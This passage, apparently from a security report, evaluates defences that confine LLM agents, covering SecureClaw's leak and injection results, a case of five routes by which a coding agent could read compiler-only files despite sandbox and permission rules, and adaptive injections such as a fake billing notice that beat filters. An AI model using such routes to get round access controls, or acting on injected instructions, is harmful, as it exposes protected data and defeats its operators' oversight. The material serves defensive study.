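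The second look makes sense for someone deciding which datasets to publish. For a gateway, that depends on how much worse it is to miss a sensitive field than to hide a harmless one.

### Testing both kinds of mistake

Ma and Schmid measured this on all 996 AgentLeak scenarios. They gave SecureClaw a correct list of protected fields, then made it overlook some at random. They counted a leak when a protected field's actual value appeared in a final answer, a message between agents or shared memory. AgentLeak's own scoring is different, so the results aren't comparable with the benchmark's usual leak rates.

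| Protected fields missed | Attacked scenarios with a leak |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18 of 496 (3.63%) |
| 5% | 44 of 496 (8.87%) |
| 10% | 65 of 496 (13.10%) |
| 20% | 85 of 496 (17.14%) |

The opposite mistake, hiding harmless fields, did little damage. When the gateway found every protected field but also hid up to 20% of the harmless ones, nothing leaked, and the agents still completed about 82% of their tasks. For these tasks, at least, a gateway should hide any field that might need protection. Hiding too much can do more harm in other work. For example, the agents that queried hospital records did much worse when a program hid whole fields instead of only the sensitive parts.

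The leak rates also understate what a hostile runtime would obtain. The scenarios have about 45 protected fields on average. In a scenario with 45 fields, a 1% miss rate leaves at least one exposed with probability

1 − 0.99⁴⁵ ≈ 36%.

Leaks occurred in only 3.63% of the attacked scenarios because the agents usually didn't repeat the values they had received.

### Why 99% of fields is not 99% of tasks

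In a real deployment, nobody supplies a correct list of fields to protect. Ma and Schmid therefore tested a detector that uses the privacy instruction, the type of application, the names of records and fields, and the declared data types to decide which fields to protect. It doesn't receive the values, so text hidden in an invoice can't cause it to leave the invoice exposed.

The detector found 44,448 of 44,799 protected fields, a recall of 99.22%. About 13% of the fields it marked were harmless. But it found every protected field in only 879 of the 996 tasks, or 88%, because one miss is enough to leave a task incompletely covered. If the misses were independent and every task had 45 protected fields, the expected share of fully covered tasks would be

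0.9922⁴⁵ ≈ 70%.

The actual share was higher because the misses clustered. The 351 missed fields fell in 117 tasks, an average of three each. If misses were independent, a detector would need about 99.98% recall to cover 99% of such tasks completely.

Task coverage is the more useful figure for a hospital that wants to know how many patients' records will reach the runtime with something exposed. Even 88% may be optimistic, since Ma and Schmid scored the detector on the tasks they had used to develop it. They also have no leak rate for this detector because they didn't run agents with it.

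In another test, agents ran under a more cautious rule that uses the schema, the description of which fields a record contains, to decide which fields to hide. No protected value leaked in any of the 996 scenarios, and the agents completed 85.9% of their tasks. That result is still compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 0.4% on similar tasks. The completion rate was slightly higher than in the test that hid harmless fields, but the runs were separate, so this doesn't show that hiding more data helps.

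A schema rule suits records with separate fields for a patient's name, diagnosis and card number. It is less useful for an email, where the secret may be one sentence in the body field. Hiding the whole field could leave the agent with nothing to work on, so the gateway has to either find the sentence or release text that may contain it.

### A file the compiler may read and the agent may not

Even when someone can list what to protect, the runtime may have a way to read it. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that works on a fluid flow simulator. The agent edits the source code, runs a compiler, reads the error messages and corrects its edits. Some of the source files contain unpublished or licensed scientific models. The compiler must open these files to build the program, but the agent must not read them, because anything it reads enters a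 transcript that leaves the machine.

The operating system can't easily distinguish the two kinds of read, because the agent starts the compiler, and both run under the same user account in the same container. The difference is that the compiler's read puts the data into an executable file on the same machine, while the agent's read puts it into the model's context window.

Roy had two ways to block reads. Permission rules in the harness refuse tool calls that match a list of forbidden commands and paths. The sandbox limits which paths the agent's shell commands, and any programs they start, can open. Roy listed fifteen routes by which the hidden text could reach the agent and worked out which of the two controls would block each one:

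| Blocked by | Routes |
|---|---|
| Both controls | 2 |
| The sandbox only | 7 |
| The permission rules only | 1 |
| Neither | 5 |

The container didn't block any of the routes, because the compiler needed the protected files inside it. The agent's written instructions contained the full rule but didn't enforce it.

Seven routes get past the permission rules because the rules match only some of the many ways to phrase a command that opens a file. The sandbox catches these by checking the path when the file is opened. However, it doesn't cover the agent's built-in file-reading tool, which only the permission rules can block. Documentation from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Roy used, confirms that the sandbox applies only to shell commands. The sandbox is also off by default, and if it fails to start, the agent normally runs its commands without it.

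On the five routes that neither control blocks, the agent gets a permitted program to read the file:

- a build script prints the file;
- the version-control system retrieves a saved copy from the project's history;
- an outside tool server reads the file for the agent;
- a script that the harness runs automatically reads it;
- the compiler prints the source code instead of compiling it.

Both controls check paths or the wording of commands, and neither can specify which program will use the data. If Roy blocked the path for every program, the compiler couldn't build the simulation, but if he exempted the compiler, the agent could use it to read the file.

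The counts describe one installation, and Roy tested only two of the fifteen routes. Both tests used decoy files, and the controls blocked both attempts. Roy classified the other thirteen routes from the rules, the vendor's documentation and how shell commands work, and no second person checked the result. The table therefore identifies gaps in the controls but doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed.

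### Why adding more rules did not close the gap

Over five weeks, Roy revised the list of forbidden commands four times, and it grew from 14 rules to 586. The first three revisions added 118, 13 and 4 new command names. The fourth added none, but it fixed an oversight: the rules had blocked fifteen commands from reading the protected folder but not the single protected file. By then the list was too long to check by reading, and any command missing from it was still allowed.

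The rules also interrupted ordinary work. They blocked 64 tool calls in seven weeks. In 54 of these, the agent had chained several commands together, and the harness blocked all of them even though the rules prohibited only one. Roy attributed only four of the blocked calls to the protected files, although the sorting method may have missed some.

Other coding tools have similar gaps. Cursor's *Ignore files* says the agent can't open ignored files directly, but terminal commands and outside tools may still be able to read them. GitHub extended file exclusions to two more versions of its coding assistant on September 2, according to *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026), but Roy reports that the company's documentation still listed agent mode in code editors as unsupported in October. GitHub also warns that information about an excluded file can reach Copilot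 indirectly, for example when the editor supplies type information from the file.

Logs can also expose sensitive data to the agent. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes an agent system that masks credentials in the chat window but logs every tool call in full. If a user later asks the agent to diagnose a problem from the log, the agent may read the credentials there and repeat them. Complete mediation therefore has to cover the trusted components' logs, backups and error reports.

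### A broker between the agent and the compiler

Roy's alternative is a broker, a trusted program that runs the build for the agent. The protected files belong to a separate user account that the agent can't access. The agent submits a version of its own code, and the broker builds it with a script that the agent can't edit, then returns a filtered reply. An ordinary user can set this up without control of the host machine.

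The broker blocks direct access to the hidden files, but the compiler's output can still contain their text. Error messages often quote the line that caused the error, and other compiler output can include the whole file. Even the finished program contains numerical constants from the hidden models. Secrecy therefore depends mainly on how the broker filters its replies.

A strict filter might return only "passed" or "failed", but that would give the agent little information for correcting its code, which is the job it was brought in to do. If the broker returns the full error message, it may also return a line of the protected file. A hostile agent could then collect the file one line at a time by submitting code that causes errors involving different parts of it. The broker could remove quotations from protected files and keep those from the agent's own code, but it would have to recognize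 hidden text in every form the compiler might print. The gateway has the same problem with free text.

With a broker, people rather than the agent also have to maintain the build script. Roy recommends a broker when the protected files rarely change and are separate from the code the agent edits. If the team is developing the protected files, the broker takes away most of the agent's usefulness.

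An administrator of the host machine can also have the operating system assign a security category to each program and file, then use a table to decide which programs may read which files. The operating system could then block the agent from reading the sensitive files while allowing the compiler to read them, but it wouldn't filter the compiler's output. Roy also examined a newer system in which every program inherits the restrictions of the one that started it, so a compiler started by the agent can't open the files either. Exempting the compiler would fix the build, but the agent could again use the compiler to read the files.

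Roy still runs the original arrangement, accepts that error messages may reveal protected lines, and has not closed the compiler route. That may be acceptable for a research group that mainly wants to prevent accidental reads. Roy doesn't assume that the model is hostile, but under this report's harsher assumption, an attacker would have the files.

### If an attacker takes over a trusted component

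Recognizing every field and covering every read still leaves the plaintext with the trusted components. Ma and Schmid set out what fails if an attacker takes over each one:

| Component | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|
| Gateway | Read protected data as it arrives, and misrepresent requests before the policy engine checks them |
| Data store | Read the stored values, and possibly make a reference point to a different document |
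| Policy engine | Approve forbidden actions, and read the requests submitted for approval |
| Executor | Carry out any action without approval, and read the values it resolves |

An optional version divides the policy engine between two services. If both follow the protocol and don't share what they see, neither learns the contents of a request beyond some permitted metadata. But an attacker who controls either service can submit a wrong result with a valid authentication code, so the system can no longer guarantee that only permitted actions go through.

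The data store most clearly trades one risk for another. Without it, an attacker who hijacks one session gets what that agent has read. With it, an attacker who breaks into the store could get the documents of every employee who uses an agent. Suppose a company has 1,000 sessions, each reading ten different documents, and each session has a 0.1% chance of being hijacked. The expected loss is ten documents. If the store holds all 10,000 documents and has a 0.1% chance of a break-in, the expected loss is also ten, but the company would lose either none of the documents or all of them.

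The store is therefore worthwhile only if it is much harder to break into than a session is to hijack. This is likely, because the store only has to save and return data. The gateway is more exposed because it processes the same hostile documents as the agent, and a malformed file could exploit a bug in the code that reads it.

Ma and Schmid recommend hardening these components, isolating their keys, keeping audit logs and monitoring them independently. The company can also limit what a break-in exposes by having the store delete each value when its last reference expires. An attacker would then find the documents agents are currently using but not those from last year.

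## What still leaks and what protection costs in full tests

Ma and Schmid tested whether the complete SecureClaw system keeps secrets from leaking while still letting the agent do its job. They ran it on AgentLeak, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB), with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model. AgentDojo gives an agent everyday tasks in simulated bank, Slack, travel and office accounts, and hides instructions in the data that its tools return. ASB measures how often an injected instruction gets an agent to call a tool the attacker chose.

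| Benchmark | What counts as a failure | No defence | SecureClaw | 95% interval for SecureClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLeak | A leak in a final answer, a message between agents or shared memory | 466 of 496 | 16 of 496 (3.23%) | 1.85–5.19% |
| AgentDojo | The agent carries out the attacker's task | 198 of 629 | 4 of 629 (0.64%) | 0.17–1.62% |
| ASB | The agent calls the attacker's tool | 1,833 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,000 | 0–0.18% |

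These reductions are large, and SecureClaw leaked nothing in separate AgentLeak tests of tool arguments, tool results and logs. The intervals account for chance variation but not for attacks unlike those in the benchmarks.

DRIFT, a defence inside the runtime, did much less to stop leaks. It plans the agent's steps in advance and uses a language model to check departures from the plan. It let only 15 of the 629 AgentDojo attacks through, but data still leaked in 358 of the 496 AgentLeak cases.

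### Permitted actions with the wrong target

All four successful AgentDojo attacks used actions that the policy allowed, so the policy engine approved the requests and the executor correctly carried them out. In three, the attacker chose the person or account the action was for. In the fourth, the agent changed the wrong item in the office account.

Likewise, if a rule lets the agent email colleagues, a hidden line in the invoice can make the agent send it to the wrong colleague. A rule that the agent may email an invoice only to its registered approver would prevent this. Ma and Schmid recommend such rules, which tie an action to a particular person, object and stage of the task. But someone has to write them, and the list of approvers has to come from a source the attacker can't edit.

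### What an authorized answer may say

Of the 16 AgentLeak cases with a leak, 15 leaked in the agent's final answer to the user, one in a message between agents, and none through shared memory. Confinement therefore almost eliminated leaks through the internal channels.

References can't determine what those replies should contain. Suppose a hospital receptionist asks when a patient's next appointment is. The agent's summary of the record includes the time and the diagnosis, which the agent needed earlier to choose a specialist. If the agent mentions both, no component has malfunctioned, because the gateway released the diagnosis under its rules and the reply went to an authorized user. AgentLeak would still count this as a leak because the question required only the time.

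Kravchenko and colleagues treat the reply to the user as another sink and check whether that user may receive everything the agent has read. Their check would block the reply if the receptionist had no right to see diagnoses. It wouldn't remove diagnoses from a reply to a doctor who has that right but asked only for the time.

Ma and Schmid don't claim that all 15 leaks had the same cause. They suggest studying summaries that release less, but the agent sometimes needs a fact for its work that doesn't belong in its answer. A filter on final answers could catch some of these cases. It would be more useful here than in an unprotected agent because confinement leaves only one main channel for the filter to cover.

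### Fewer completed tasks, little delay

Without an attack, the undefended agent completed 68 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks (70.10%), and the agent with SecureClaw completed 59 (60.82%), about one-eighth fewer. Under attack, the agent with SecureClaw completed tasks more often than the undefended agent (56.6% versus 47.2%), because many attacks diverted the undefended agent from its work.

On AgentLeak, the protected agent completed 77.0% of ordinary tasks and 74.6% of tasks with an attacker. Ma and Schmid don't report a completion rate for an undefended agent on this benchmark, so it is unclear how many failures the protection caused.

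Policy checks add little delay. A check took 15 milliseconds on average, and 95% of checks took no more than about 32. A call to the language model takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds. In a job with 20 model calls and 20 checks, the model calls would take 10 to 40 seconds and the checks about 0.3 seconds. The optional version with two policy services took 149 milliseconds per check, or about 3 seconds for the same job.

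Ma and Schmid ran these tests on a single computer, so the measurements exclude the time requests would take to travel between separate servers. Most of the test requests also stopped at the policy check without carrying out an action. Ma and Schmid don't estimate the labour of listing every sensitive field and writing the policies, which may well be the larger cost for a company.

### Safe suggestions after a refusal

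Ma and Schmid measured how much the safe suggestions in the executor's refusals help by running the same tasks with and without them. The suggestions raised the number of completed tasks from 35 to 43 out of 50 on ASB (70% to 86%) and from 12 to 20 out of 30 on AgentLeak, where they added about one tool call for every three tasks. No attack succeeded in either condition.

On ASB, the suggestions helped most against the simplest attacks, which add an instruction to the prompt. The refusal let the agent start again with a cleaner plan. The gain was only eight tasks in each test, so it is more certain that the suggestions helped than how much they helped.

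Ma and Schmid attribute SecureClaw's high completion rate on ASB to these suggestions, but their results only partly support this. The agent with SecureClaw completed 70% of the tasks without any suggestions, while the agent with no defence and the one with Faramesh each completed less than 4% in the full test. Most of SecureClaw's advantage must therefore come from something else in its set-up, which this experiment doesn't identify.

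Kravchenko and colleagues' monitor searches for steps that would make the blocked call permissible, such as completing a missing prerequisite, instead of using fixed templates. If the registered rules allow no such steps, the search returns nothing. The search can give the agent more specific help than templates, but only if someone has described the possible steps to the monitor beforehand.

### CaMeL and Progent on the same tasks

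Ma and Schmid also ran two other defences, CaMeL and Progent, on the same AgentDojo tasks. They ran CaMeL with its program written in advance. Progent checks each tool call against permission rules that a language model writes for the task.

| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 198 of 629 | 297 of 629 (47.2%) | 68 of 97 (70.1%) |
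| CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 195 of 629 (31.0%) | 29 of 97 (29.9%) |
| Progent | 24 of 629 | 337 of 629 (53.6%) | 59 of 97 (60.8%) |
| SecureClaw | 4 of 629 | 356 of 629 (56.6%) | 59 of 97 (60.8%) |

CaMeL gave the best protection but completed the fewest tasks. SecureClaw and Progent completed the same number of ordinary tasks, but SecureClaw stopped more attacks. The table doesn't cover secrecy because Ma and Schmid didn't run CaMeL or Progent on AgentLeak.

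They used the other teams' published code but connected it to the benchmark with their own adapters, and a poor adapter could lower a system's score. An independent test suggests that this doesn't explain CaMeL's low score. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group despite the shared surname, tested CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini on three of AgentDojo's four sets of tasks. CaMeL completed 26.3% of the tasks, compared with 66.7% for an undefended agent.

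The choice of model matters more. With the newer GPT-5.4-mini, CaMeL completed 52.6% of tasks in the same test. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites CaMeL's original result with OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, which completed 77% of tasks under attack, against 84% without the defence. Weak models seem to struggle to write a whole program in advance, as CaMeL requires, so SecureClaw's lead over CaMeL might shrink considerably with a better model.

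Progent's results also show that AgentDojo completion rates may not carry over to other work. Ma and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. An agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of the tasks without a defense and 6.7% with Progent. They left CaMeL out of that test because it would have needed extensive new policies. SecureClaw also depends on policies, and its AgentDojo results don't show how it would do on tasks like these.

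### Results with newer models

The main tests used the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini, which is now far behind current models. Ma and Schmid later repeated all of ASB with four other models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.6-Luna, Qwen3.7-Plus and the small open-weight Qwen3-8B. None of the 2,000 attacks succeeded against any of them, and the agents completed between 83.6% and 94.2% of their tasks.

Without SecureClaw, all three models were vulnerable: 49.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, 64.6% against GPT-5.6-Luna and 85.4% against Qwen3.7-Plus. With SecureClaw, one would expect consistent results across models because the executor applies the same checks whichever model proposes the action.

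Leaks in final answers, by contrast, depend on the model, because the model writes them. Ma and Schmid tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, on only 50 AgentLeak cases. None leaked, but that is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 7%, so it doesn't show that the newer model does better than the 3.23% in the main test. They report no AgentDojo results for SecureClaw with a newer model.

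### Substituted references and automatic approval

The test software also helped the agent in two ways that affect the completion rates. First, trusted code replaced references with the real values, both in tool calls and before the benchmark scored the result. It did this because AgentDojo often checks for an exact string, such as the right email address, but a SecureClaw agent may hold only a reference like EMAIL_REF_3.

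Ma and Schmid reran AgentDojo with and without this substitution to measure its effect. The agent completed 55 of the 97 ordinary tasks with it and 45 without it. Under attack, it completed 331 of 629 with it and 282 without it. Filling in tool calls is part of the design, so the higher figures are the fairer estimate for a company whose tools all go through the executor. The agent would complete fewer tasks if some tools couldn't accept references, or if users received answers containing unresolved references.

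Results also varied between runs. With the same settings, the agent completed 55 ordinary tasks in this run and 59 in the main one, while successful attacks fell from four to one. Ma and Schmid ran the attacked bank and Slack tasks three times, and the main run had the highest completion rate on both sets. The estimate that protection reduces the number of completed tasks by nine may therefore be somewhat too low.

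The second kind of help was automatic approval. A benchmark has no user to give the confirmations that SecureClaw may require. On AgentLeak, the software confirmed the release of final answers on the user's behalf, provided the policy already allowed the release. The completion rates of 77.0% and 74.6% are therefore for a user who approves every such request. Ma and Schmid have no matching run without automatic approval, so its effect is unknown. A careful user might have stopped some of the 15 leaks, but only by reading the answers before approving them. The AgentDojo runs and the main ASB run needed no confirmations, so automatic approval did not affect their results.

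### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A more serious limitation is that the attacks in these benchmarks were fixed in advance. The AgentDojo runs used one family of injections, and the ASB runs used five, including a false claim that the original task is finished and an instruction to the model to ignore its context. In the ASB runs, the injected text also arrived with the user's own request, which makes the attack less like one hidden in an invoice.

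A defense can stop nearly all attacks on such tests and still be bypassed, as *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) shows. The researchers had a language model remove suspicious text from tool results before the agent read them. With GPT-4o, this simple filter reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 57.69% to 0.02%, but the researchers still got past it, for example with an injection written in Braille.

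They also found that ASB counts any call to one of the attacker's tools as a success, even if the tool is harmless. A policy that refuses every tool the task doesn't need would therefore score zero, however the attacker words the injection. This may be why Faramesh also scored zero. Such a policy is useful, but it is harder to stop attacks that misuse a tool the agent needs, as the four successful attacks on AgentDojo did.

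An adaptive attacker changes the injection in response to the defence. Ma and colleagues automated this with a language model that writes an injection, receives only its success rate, and revises it over six rounds. Against PIGuard, a filter trained to recognize injections, the success rate with GPT-4o-mini rose from zero with fixed attacks to 28.0% with adaptive ones. In one case, the fixed attack was an obvious command to the agent, which the filter removed. The adaptive version was an ordinary-looking bill with a notice that the payee's account had changed. The filter did not remove it, and the agent paid the attacker.

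Defences that apply fixed rules to actions have held up better so far. In the same tests with GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate stayed at zero against CaMeL, and against Progent it went from 8.2% with fixed attacks to 7.7% with adaptive ones. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a small open-weight model and found success rates of 4.2% for fixed attacks and 2.6% for an adaptive one. They used a single handwritten attack template and caution that a stronger, optimized attack might do better.

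This is encouraging for SecureClaw, whose executor also applies fixed rules. But the fake billing notice could exploit the weakness behind three of its four failures on AgentDojo. If the policy lets the agent pay whatever account an invoice names, the executor will approve a payment to the attacker's account just as it would one to the vendor's. An attacker who could keep trying would focus on permitted actions like this, and so would probably succeed more than 0.64% of the time.

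As of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a replication or an adaptive test of SecureClaw. They could do so, because its code is public and *APEX* (2026) has already adapted the method of Ma and colleagues to ASB, optimizing a separate attack against each defence. But these methods are mainly designed to make an agent take a harmful action. Testing confinement would also require an attacker who tries to get secrets into the planning summaries or the final answers, where SecureClaw still lets information through.
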